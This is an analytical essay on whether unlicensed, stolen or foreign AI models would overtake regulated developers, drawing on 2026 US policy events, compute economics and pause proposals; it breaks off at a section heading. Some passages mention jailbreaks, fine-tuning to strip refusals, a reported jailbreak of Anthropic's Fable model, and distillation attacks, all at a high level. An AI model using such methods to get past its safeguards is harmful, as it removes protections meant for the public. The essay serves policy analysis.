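# Would Unlicensed or Criminal AI Models Overtake Regulated Developers?

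## The question and the terms it uses

The debate over unlicensed AI models is about what happens when a government limits what lawful developers may train or release, while people outside its reach keep building, copying or stealing capable models. Some critics of regulation expect the unlicensed models to overtake the lawful ones. Others expect them to stay behind, mainly for lack of computing power. A third view is that a model can stay well behind and still do the damage the rules are meant to prevent.

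The question became practical in the United States in June 2026, when a Commerce Department order led the AI company Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for every customer. By December, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would let the federal government block dangerous models.

### Weights, copies and control

The models behind chatbots and coding assistants consist mostly of weights, which are numbers learned in training. During training, a developer's computers process vast quantities of text and other data and gradually adjust the weights to improve the model's outputs. Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models at a given time, occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Compute usually means the chips and their running time together, and developers measure training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.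 Inference is running a finished model to answer a user's request. The weights stay fixed, and each answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training.

Anyone who has a model's weights and enough hardware can run the model without having trained it, which is why much of the argument about regulation is about who has the weights.

With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and offers access only through its own service, so it can refuse requests, keep records, expel a customer or turn the model off. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes safeguards against the use of one model in cyberattacks, monitoring to catch anyone who got past them, and 30-day retention of customer data so that staff could study "jailbreaks", or tricks that get a model around its safeguards. The company doubted that any developer could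 yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall such a model after its release, and that users can strip out its safeguards with jailbreaks or by fine-tuning, which is brief extra training on new examples. Recall is impossible because people can copy the file and run it on their own machines with no connection to the developer, and taking the original off a website doesn't remove those copies. The developer can publish a safer version later but cannot make anybody switch to it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, therefore holds that the developer loses control at the moment of publication.

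### What governments can limit

A government can restrain lawful developers by limiting model releases, model training, or how fast capabilities grow.

Limits on release govern who may use a finished model, and when. The NTIA, a telecommunications and information agency in the Commerce Department, has described staged release, in which a developer gradually widens access while studying the effects, and a rule requiring an agency's approval before anyone publishes a model's weights.

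President Trump signed a much milder measure, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their abilities in hacking and cyberdefence. Agencies were to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The 30 days are counted back from the release to those partners, which may come well before the public release. The order also states that nothing in these provisions authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

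Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the government sent Anthropic a mandatory export-control directive covering two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The two have the same underlying capabilities, but Fable has more safeguards and is meant for general use (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The directive required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The company could not check each user's nationality in real time, Khawam notes, so it shut both models off for everyone.

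Officials feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Anthropic replied that it knew of only one narrow method, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that the flaws Fable found were minor and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

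On 26 June the department cleared Mythos for "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported, and more than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had added a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests. Every step depended on the models being closed. A developer that had already published the weights could have done little in response to the same letter beyond taking down its own copy.

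Meanwhile, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the United States now had a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* made the same argument after the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in August and declined to publish it. The events of June fit that reading better than they fit the order's disclaimer. But the letter to Anthropic relied on export controls, a separate power, so it is weak evidence of how the framework operates.

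A limit on training applies before there is a model to release. A government might cap the compute that goes into a single model, for instance, or require a permit to start training. A limit on pace concerns when models are developed. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when AIs above a chosen level of capability are developed in a given jurisdiction. The phrase comes from an open letter of July 2026 in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for such pacing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the same cause that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In practice the two kinds of limit overlap, since a cap on compute is one way to slow the growth of capabilities.

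Whether a rule limits release or limits training or pace matters a good deal for who gets ahead. A company that may not release its best model can still train a better one and use it in-house, so the lawful frontier keeps advancing out of public sight, while limits on training or pace hold the frontier back.

The three bills before Congress in December 2026 differ on this point. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, and leave stronger state laws in force.

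- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, is a licensing law for release: a developer would need approval before putting out an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act, in Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Like MONITOR, it relies on independent organisations to check the models.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies used them even internally. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. Those two powers amount to limits on pace and on training.

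The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also promise civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The emergency authority would take effect almost at once, but most of the rest of the draft would wait 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and none of the three bills is law.

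### Sources outside the rules

A regulated developer is one that is subject to rules of this sort and follows them. An unlicensed source is any supplier of models that operates outside those rules. The phrase "criminal or unlicensed" AI covers suppliers whose legal positions have little in common and who would respond very differently to a ban.

Foreign developers that publish weights lawfully at home commit no crime. Their models are unlicensed only in countries whose rules the developers never had to meet, and people there may usually download them unless the government forbids it. Some US officials have hinted at restrictions on Chinese open models, according to Tech Policy Press. These foreign developers can hire openly, raise money and rent data centres, all of which are harder for a developer hiding from the law.

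Theft is at the other extreme. Breaking into a company's computers to take its weights is a crime in the United States and most other countries, and an employee who leaks them may be stealing a trade secret. It is less clear whether someone who later downloads the leaked file commits an offence, since that depends on the country and on what the person knew. American legislators have begun to treat such thefts as a danger to the public as well as a loss to the owner. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the July version of the FRONTIER Act classes unauthorised access to weights as a "critical safety incident", along with losing control of a model.

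Distillation can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. The copier sends the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Doing it to a rival's model usually breaks the terms of service, which is primarily a contract matter, though using false identities or stolen accounts can make it fraud. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) announced a bipartisan bill in July that would let companies share information about "distillation attacks" by foreign adversaries and coordinate their responses.

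Secret training is the hardest case to classify because no federal law yet requires permission to train a model. It would be an offence in itself only if Congress limited training. For now, a secret trainer breaks the law only by doing something else illegal, such as smuggling chips or ignoring the duties that California and New York place on frontier developers. A developer might also avoid regulation without hiding. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew, counted a company as a "frontier developer" only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell would have fallen outside that definition.

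Finally, criminals modify public models, for example by fine-tuning one until it no longer refuses to write malicious software. Open-weight licences commonly permit modification, so the crime generally lies in how people use the result. Executive Order 14409 also focuses on use. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing statutes on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. Some products that look like criminal models are only wrappers, which pass requests to someone else's model under their own name. A wrapper around a closed model stops working when the developer finds and closes the account it uses.

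These sources supply one another with models. A foreign company can distil an American model and publish the result, which a criminal can then modify.

### What it would mean to outpace lawful developers

The most literal sense of "outpace" is to have the most capable model. Progress in open-weight models is usually measured by their lag, the number of months since the best closed models reached the level that open-weight models have now. If unlicensed models overtook the others in this sense, the lag would shrink to zero and then reverse. But the lag compares only models that outsiders can test, so it leaves out any that lawful developers are holding back or that others have trained in secret. Under a strict limit on release, the best model available to the public might well be an unlicensed one, even if a lawful company had a better model that it left unused or let only its staff use.

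Having the most users is different from having the most capable model. Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people when Anthropic withdrew it, and a product on that scale depends on convenience, price and trust as well as capability. Open-weight models also appeal to businesses because they are easier to adapt to specialised work, so they could win most of the market even if they were second-best in capability. A stolen frontier model held by a single intelligence service would rank first in capability but have almost no users.

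Which models cause the most harm depends on capability thresholds. Suppose a certain level of skill is enough to find the security holes in a hospital's software. A model that reaches that level a year after the frontier models is still dangerous to any hospital that has not fixed the holes, and more so if nobody monitors its use. The danger therefore depends on preparation time, the period in which defenders have a capability before it becomes available without safeguards. The June order was partly an attempt to use that time. It called for early access for trusted partners and better access to defensive tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

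The dispute over Fable also depended on a threshold. If Anthropic was right that other public models could find the same flaws, withdrawing the strongest model did little to prevent that particular harm. Officials worried about hostile actors getting past the safeguards, and presumably had more dangerous abilities in mind.

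## The case that limits on lawful developers favour unlicensed ones

Opponents of licensing often warn that strict rules on AI would hand the technology to people who ignore rules. In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Rules bind only the developers who obey them.
2. The means to build capable models, or to copy them, are spreading.
3. When a government restricts lawful models, people who want the missing capabilities turn to models without the restriction.
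4. Limits on lawful developers therefore shift the lead, the users or the harm to suppliers outside the rules.

Of the three outcomes in the conclusion, a lead for unlicensed developers is the hardest to reach, because they would have to keep improving their models while the rules held lawful developers back. The argument's best-known proponents expect different outcomes.

The premise about obedience also covers developers who never fall under a rule. According to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, the voluntary American review set up in 2026 apparently excludes open-weight models, including Chinese ones. Officials could at least try to extend the review to those models' developers, whereas a thief would ignore it.

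### Enforcing a licence

In 2023, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that licensing would be hard to enforce. They were answering proposals to let only licensed companies build the most advanced models, a policy they called non-proliferation. A malicious developer could train a model without a licence, so the government would have to search for unlicensed training runs. One suggestion was to make data centres report customers who used a lot of compute. But better chips and algorithms keep lowering the cost of reaching any given level of ability, so the reporting threshold would have to keep falling and the surveillance would have to expand. Narayanan and Kapoor put the cost of training Falcon, then a leading open model, at under $1 million. They concluded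 that licensing would buy "a few years of time" at most.

This reasoning applies to a fixed level of ability. Matching the best model of 2023 gets cheaper every year, but the best models keep improving, and licensed companies benefit from falling costs too. The argument is therefore a reason to expect that unlicensed developers will eventually exceed any limit a government sets on ability, but not that they will lead. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't claim that they would. They expected licensing to leave a handful of large companies in control of the best models, with thousands of apps sharing the flaws of whichever model they all relied on.

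The two have since changed their emphasis. In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they still called non-proliferation infeasible to enforce, but they gave more space to the argument that it is brittle, because a government that relies on keeping powerful models scarce has little to fall back on when weights leak or an adversary learns to train its own. In the institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, published shortly before the executive order of June 2026, they described the gap between the frontier and publicly available capabilities as "at most a few months, not years". They conceded that American export controls on chips were "a modest intervention" and that testing models before release could, if done well, give defenders time to prepare. By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing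 quadrant in responses to AI*, expected highly capable models to stay widely available and wanted policy to centre on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

The present gap of a few months reflects a world where companies may publish weights and almost anyone can pay for access to a frontier model. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that real enforcement would mean restricting both. The gap is therefore a poor guide to how much time a strict licensing law would gain, though it may be a fair guide for a rule that applies only to closed American models.

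Other writers doubt that governments would cooperate well enough to enforce limits. A Hoover Institution paper on frontier AI lists obstacles including national self-interest, the difficulty of verifying compliance and the benefits of AI, which erode support for lasting restraint. Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, compares AI with offshore finance, in which companies choose the most convenient laws from many countries. He imagines a firm that, to sell election misinformation, sets up a holding company in Bermuda, licenses an algorithm from Ireland, leases a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits through Guernsey. Shipowners already register vessels in Panama or Liberia to escape stricter rules at home. Nussbaum reasons that digital systems will be even harder to regulate than ships, which are large and easy to track.

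The comparison fits firms that use a finished model better than it fits frontier training, because a shell company can run a copied file almost anywhere. A shipowner can keep the same ship and change only its paperwork, but a developer that leaves the United States has to find another country with enough chips and electricity. Nussbaum accepted that the most effective systems of 2023 mostly belonged to large firms with a lot to lose. His forecast depends on models becoming smaller and cheaper.

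### Concentrated power

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, also thought that controls on models would fail, but he worried more about the kind of society they would produce. He compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen. Nobody can guarantee that such a tool will never do harm, he argued, so a regulator who insists on safety must keep the model itself from the public and allow access only through a narrow service such as ChatGPT.

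People who hold the full model can retrain it, study its workings and use it to build better ones, while everyone else can only use it as a service. Howard argues that if AI becomes enormously powerful, nobody without a full model could compete, so everybody who cares about money or power would try to get one. Some would train their own, which he estimates would cost around $100 million, an amount most governments and many large companies could afford. Others would turn to bribery, blackmail or theft. He foresees a world of "haves" and "have-nots", with organised crime among the haves.

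In Howard's account, criminals join the licensed companies in pulling ahead of the law-abiding public, but they do not overtake those companies. His complaint about concentration assumes that the big companies stay strong, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that licensing would put outlaws in the lead. Both complaints can hold only if licensing stops universities and start-ups but not thieves, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor expected.

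He proposed regulating how people use models, especially in risky settings such as medicine, and leaving development unregulated. His argument is weakest on the supply of stolen weights. He pointed out that data thieves are skilled and that files are easy to copy. This makes theft plausible, but it doesn't show that criminals would regularly obtain the best models or have the hardware to run them.

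### Displaced users

More recently, in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Vinicius Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, warned against restricting open-weight models "without governed alternatives". He expects such restrictions to push people towards informal use, foreign providers and smuggled hardware, where hardly anybody can audit what they do. His concern is the loss of oversight, which could happen even if the unsupervised models were mediocre. He also worries about poorer countries, many of which cannot train a large model and depend on adapting models published by others.

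Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Justice Department broke it up. He also cites a survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The smuggling shows that some buyers will break the law to get scarce chips. The survey is weaker support because it concerns employers' bans and mixes suspicion with evidence. It also provides little information about unlicensed models, since a "public tool" may be an ordinary hosted chatbot. A test of displacement would need to compare what people used before and after a government restriction, and neither example does this.

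Gomes supports some limits. He wants secure hardware in AI chips that would record large training runs and tie the most capable models to approved machines. He also expects subsidised access to monitored cloud services to keep more users within reach of auditors. Someone could accept his whole argument and still favour tight control of frontier training. His plan relies on the concentration of advanced chipmaking, where Nvidia dominates design and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates fabrication. Narayanan and Kapoor, who make another of the main arguments against restriction, hold that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium in nuclear weapons. They and Gomes therefore disagree about whether hardware gives governments a workable point of control.

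The shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026 was a test case for this argument. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* notes that the Chinese company Zhipu released an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, the next day. The American think tank says the model performs within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the price. It argues that the 18-day shutdown helped Chinese developers and showed foreign customers that Washington could switch off American models.

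Zhipu must have trained GLM 5.2 before the order, so the order cannot explain how good the model was. The order could have affected how many people adopted the model, but R Street gives no count of users who switched.

R Street has better evidence that restricting one model does not stop others from matching what it can do. In April, Anthropic limited Mythos to a small group of organisations under Project Glasswing, to give defenders a head start in finding software flaws. Within weeks, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same codebases by combining older open-weight models. This is a serious problem for any rule aimed at a single product, although flaws are easier to find when a team already knows which codebases contain serious ones.

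Other commentators apply the argument to American open-weight models. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* predicts that stopping their release would push users worldwide towards Chinese ones, which accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) likewise expects that rules penalising open weights would give other countries the lead in open models, and an industry letter that Microsoft (2026) posted also calls for a strong American open ecosystem. In this version of the argument, the suppliers who gain are lawful foreign companies, and the concern is influence over which models the world builds on.

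The 41% share of downloads is evidence that users have an alternative, but not that restrictions push them to it, because the share grew while American companies were free to publish weights. Just Security concedes that downloads are also a poor guide to products or revenue. The alternative may not last, as R Street reports that Beijing appears to be considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models.

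### Guns and encryption

Supporters of open weights have adapted a slogan against gun control to argue that "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* explains their reasoning that bad people will get open-weight models regardless, and good people can use the same models to defend themselves.

The comparison with guns works best for models that are already public. A ban on publishing weights would leave existing copies in circulation, just as a ban on gun sales would leave existing guns, and weights are even harder to confiscate. The self-defence argument also has some force, particularly if hosted models refuse legitimate security work.

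But few proposals would outlaw AI. Under a licensing law, ordinary people could still use approved models, quite possibly better than the outlaws' own, so the "only" in the slogan would be false. Guns also age differently from AI models. A decades-old pistol is about as dangerous to an unprotected person as it ever was, while an old hacking model becomes less useful as defenders repair the flaws it can find. Outlaws would therefore have to keep getting new models, and the slogan gives no reason to think they could.

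The other common analogy is with encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. As Narayanan and Kapoor recount, the US government put export controls on encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself access to encrypted communications, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption went on to secure online banking and shopping. Narayanan and Kapoor take the episode as a warning against imposing extraordinary controls by default.

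Published model weights spread much as encryption software does. Both are files that cross borders in minutes, and a national rule restricts publishers within its jurisdiction the most.

The analogy with encryption fails because frontier models are much harder to produce. A skilled programmer could write strong encryption on an ordinary computer, and anyone with the code had the whole invention and could improve it, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. Astral Codex Ten's author recalls opposing OpenAI's original plan to be open in 2016, on the assumption that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with a copy could become a frontier laboratory. Instead, the author writes, people with open weights "can use it but not improve upon it". That is slightly too strong, because fine-tuning can make a model better at particular tasks, but it doesn't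 produce the next frontier model.

Howard answered this in 2023 by suggesting that volunteers could pool their gaming computers over the internet to train large models, as they had already done for scientific projects. If that worked for the most advanced models, training would be nearly as hard to police as writing code, and the encryption analogy would regain much of its force.

### The facts in dispute

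How much of the case survives depends on a handful of factual claims:

- Developers outside the rules can get enough compute to train frontier models, whether by smuggling chips, renting them abroad or pooling small machines. Without this, unlicensed developers could hardly take the lead by their own training.
- Followers keep advancing when the leaders slow down. If they depend heavily on copying the leaders' models and methods, a limit on the leaders would slow them as well.
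- Companies somewhere keep publishing weights that are close enough to the frontier to be a real substitute for restricted models.
- Thieves can take the best weights and run them at a useful scale, as Howard expected.
- People who lose access to a lawful model switch to an unlicensed one in large numbers, and criminals get something from unlicensed models that they cannot get from ordinary ones.
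- Governments cannot do much about weights that are already public, or about foreign developers who publish more.

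## The case that unlicensed developers would stay behind

The opposite view rests on the cost of advancing the frontier. A few companies produce better models each year by spending ever more on chips, experiments and researchers. Criminals and volunteers can copy what those companies have built, but they cannot pay for the next advance, so even a stolen copy of the best model falls behind once its owner finishes a better one.

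OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 spending, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI also estimates that the five richest developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest is spread among cloud customers, smaller developers and systems that choose advertisements and videos, so an unlicensed developer would have to gather a great many of those chips in one project.

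### Competing with a tenth of the compute

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks how a developer with a tenth of its rivals' compute could keep up. Some companies are in that position. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. Such a developer can try to invent better methods than its rivals, copy their methods, or train on their models' outputs. Only inventing better methods could put it ahead, because the other two approaches can at best bring it level with its rivals. A saving narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer developer more, so a technique that halves everyone's costs would leave a tenfold gap unchanged.

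Ho expects richer companies, if anything, to invent faster than poorer ones. Having few chips does have some advantages, because a developer has to be economical and can gamble on a strange idea, since it loses less if a training run fails. But finding out whether an idea works at scale takes compute, which is why AI companies use most of theirs for experiments. Some inventions also help more in larger training runs, including the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Richer companies also pay better. Ho puts the salary of a junior research scientist at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI developed the modern Transformer-based language model and the "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering.

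Even a copier that understood everything about a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three more months for its own training run, while the leader moved on. Copying can still be quick. A small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, within seven months and with few published details. Several companies also had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But the leaders copy too, and open-weight developers are easy to copy from. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying doesn't give them all they need.

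Ho thinks distillation is the most promising option for followers. Ho guesses that it cuts the compute a follower needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold, and that it saves more compute for a follower who wants only a narrow skill. The leaders can limit distillation by keeping their best models to themselves.

Ho concludes that a tenfold shortfall in compute is probably too large to make up, but doesn't rule out that a big algorithmic breakthrough could overcome it. Ho admits that much of this is informed guesswork. The conclusion needs much less support when applied to criminals, because a gang would have far less than a tenth of the leaders' compute and could not advertise for staff. MiniMax and Zhipu, by contrast, are established companies that can recruit openly and raise money.

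### Perpetual catch-up

Open-weight models are an ongoing test of the argument, since most of their developers have less compute than the leading closed ones. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026), who advocates for open models and helps build them at the research institute Ai2, estimated in February 2026 that they were about six months behind the best closed models. He thought the gap was holding steady, although every four to six months a new open-weight model sets off talk that it is closing. He considered a lag of six to nine months by far the most likely future. He argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up on the previous ones.

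Lambert also admits to some surprise that open models stay so close, given how much more the leading American companies can spend. A rough calculation suggests that he is right to be surprised. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Better algorithms have meanwhile cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, on the historical trend cited by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Together these make a leader's compute about twelve times as productive each year. A follower with equally good methods would then trail by:

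lag in years = log(compute shortfall) ÷ log(yearly growth) = log 10 ÷ log 12 ≈ 0.93

The formula gives a lag of about 11 months. A lag of six months would mean that followers had made up roughly a factor of three by other means, which fits Ho's guess about distillation. For a group with a thousandth of the leaders' compute, the same formula gives a lag of nearly three years, and worse methods would lengthen it. But as long as the trends continue, the lag stays finite however small the group's share of compute.

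Open models may lag further behind than published scores suggest. Lambert thinks public benchmarks overstate their abilities because developers can tune a model to a well-known test. He expects that open models could win outright only if something fundamental changed, such as a hundredfold fall in the cost of training or a way to merge models that different groups had trained separately. He considers China the most likely place for such a discovery because its laboratories build openly on one another's work. A lawful company would probably be the one to make it.

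### Why chips are easier to control than files

The need for compute also gives governments something to regulate. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the first full statement of this argument. They share the worry of licensing's critics that rules on information may hold back only the law-abiding. Data, algorithms and weights are all information, but chips differ from them in four ways:

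- **Detectability.** The chips for a frontier training run usually sit in a large building that draws a lot of power and needs heavy cooling.
- **Excludability.** Whoever has a chip can keep other people off it, and a chip that is busy with one person's work cannot do another's. Hackers may get into a data centre, but the owner can throw them out after noticing the intrusion.
- **Quantifiability.** Inspectors can count chips and measure how fast each one works.
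- **Concentrated supply.** Besides Nvidia and TSMC, the supply chain depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of a machine that TSMC needs for its most advanced chips.

Sastry and colleagues estimate that high-end AI chips made up about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. A government could therefore require cloud companies to report very large customers, or keep a register of who owns these chips, without bothering ordinary computer users.

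Narayanan and Kapoor expected that any reporting threshold would have to keep falling, but a threshold aimed at frontier models could rise with the compute the best models need. Sastry and colleagues say this depends on larger training runs continuing to produce better models. They also accept that people can smuggle chips and that some dangerous specialised models need little compute. They advise using the most powerful, governable compute to build defences before those risks spread.

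*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) has since examined the claim about detectability more closely. It measures sites in H100-equivalents, each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and finds that satellites can usually detect a site of 10,000 because its cooling plant looks wrong for a building of its size. A site of 1,000 uses the kind of cooling found on hospitals and hotels, and a site of 100 fits in a shipping container. The 10,000 cut-off rests on a single open-source study, in which a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. If the owner is actively hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000, though they consider the upper end difficult to conceal. A project of that size would need the resources of a state or a large company, so the possibility of hiding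 one does little to help a criminal gang reach the frontier.

### What supporters of a pause say about outlaws

PauseAI, a volunteer group that campaigns to halt frontier development, has more reason than most to worry about anyone who carries on. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, it accepts that a rogue actor, perhaps a state, might continue in secret. But it argues that tracking chip sales would expose some of this work, and that a ban would remove the commercial motive for much of the rest. Its *FAQ* adds that human-level AI takes "hordes of engineers with million-dollar paychecks" and an unrestricted supply of very complex hardware.

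PauseAI thinks non-state groups would be unlikely to gather enough resources in secret for at least a decade after the big companies could build such a system. It doesn't show how it calculated that estimate, which looks too long if research continues. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, a job that takes 100,000 chips now would take about two in ten years. The estimate is much more plausible if the ban also stops most progress in algorithms. PauseAI supports this but expects it to be harder to enforce.

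Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence (AI far better than humans at all thinking tasks) to be catastrophic if it comes soon. Their proposed treaty would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. The treaty would also ban research that makes frontier training more efficient, because of the threefold yearly trend. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeated the proposal in May.

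The limit of 16 chips is hundreds of times smaller than anything satellites can reliably find. MIRI's plan would therefore have to depend on sales records, informers and inspections to catch small groups, and some would surely escape. Its supporters answer that those groups would be slow. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that research bans "wouldn't stop everyone" but says that people working outside the law, without funding or respectable colleagues, would make less progress. A reader's comment under MIRI's post on covert projects makes the same argument about groups resembling drug cartels, because few people have the necessary know-how and both social pressure and the police would discourage them from joining.

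These arguments are fairly convincing about building a new frontier model, but less so about running or modifying an existing one, for which a small hidden cluster may be enough.

### Developers in countries without the rules

A well-funded company in a country that has not adopted the rules has none of a gang's handicaps. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a pause would push research underground and "to countries with looser regulations and safety requirements". The move abroad is the bigger problem for the argument from compute. The developers in Ho's analysis are mostly lawful Chinese companies, and their tenfold shortfall could shrink. In April 2026 Ho thought the gap between American and Chinese AI was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because of American export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production.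 After that, smuggled, rented or domestically made chips might close the gap.

Ho also assumes that the leaders keep improving their models. If a law stopped them from training better ones, a follower could catch up by copying them and then overtake them without being more inventive.

Most supporters of a pause agree that one country cannot manage it alone. MIRI calls a halt by the leading country alone "most likely insufficient". Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without wider enforcement might gain a couple of years. PauseAI is less consistent. Its paper *The Feasibility of a Pause* claims that a ban in the United States, or even just in California, could pause cutting-edge development because everyone else is "pretty far behind", which is hard to reconcile with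 a six-month gap. *Building the Pause Button* more cautiously says that no single country is likely to pause, since it would bear the economic cost while others gained. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* proposes conditional agreements, so that no country puts itself at a disadvantage.

Supporters of a treaty reply that foreign developers are a problem between states, and that states can pressure one another in ways that wouldn't work on a gang. A company with a giant data centre has a known location and a government that other states can pressure. MIRI proposes denying chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty and forbidding members' citizens to help those countries' projects. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could escalate to sanctions, cyberattacks and finally seizing or disabling hardware. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran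 as precedents, since both faced sanctions and sabotage over their nuclear programmes. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, which is a bad sign for a treaty that has to succeed every time.

Leaving foreign developers to diplomacy is reasonable, but it offers little reassurance about a law that one country passes alone. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. Until it does, the argument from compute supports limits on release, which let a country's own developers keep training, more than it supports a national halt to training.

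## The case that models which stay behind can still do the harm

For some harms, it hardly matters who has the best model. A group whose model can help a novice make a dangerous virus can use it no matter how far ahead the leading companies are. On this view, the rules could fail even if regulated developers always kept their lead, because the risk depends on when that level of ability becomes available without safeguards and how well society has prepared by then.

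Henry Papadatos of the safety non-profit SaferAI says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, Zhipu's open-weight model, which was a few months behind leading American models on hacking and biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. The weaker model would have been more useful to somebody with bad intentions.

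### How a fixed level of ability spreads

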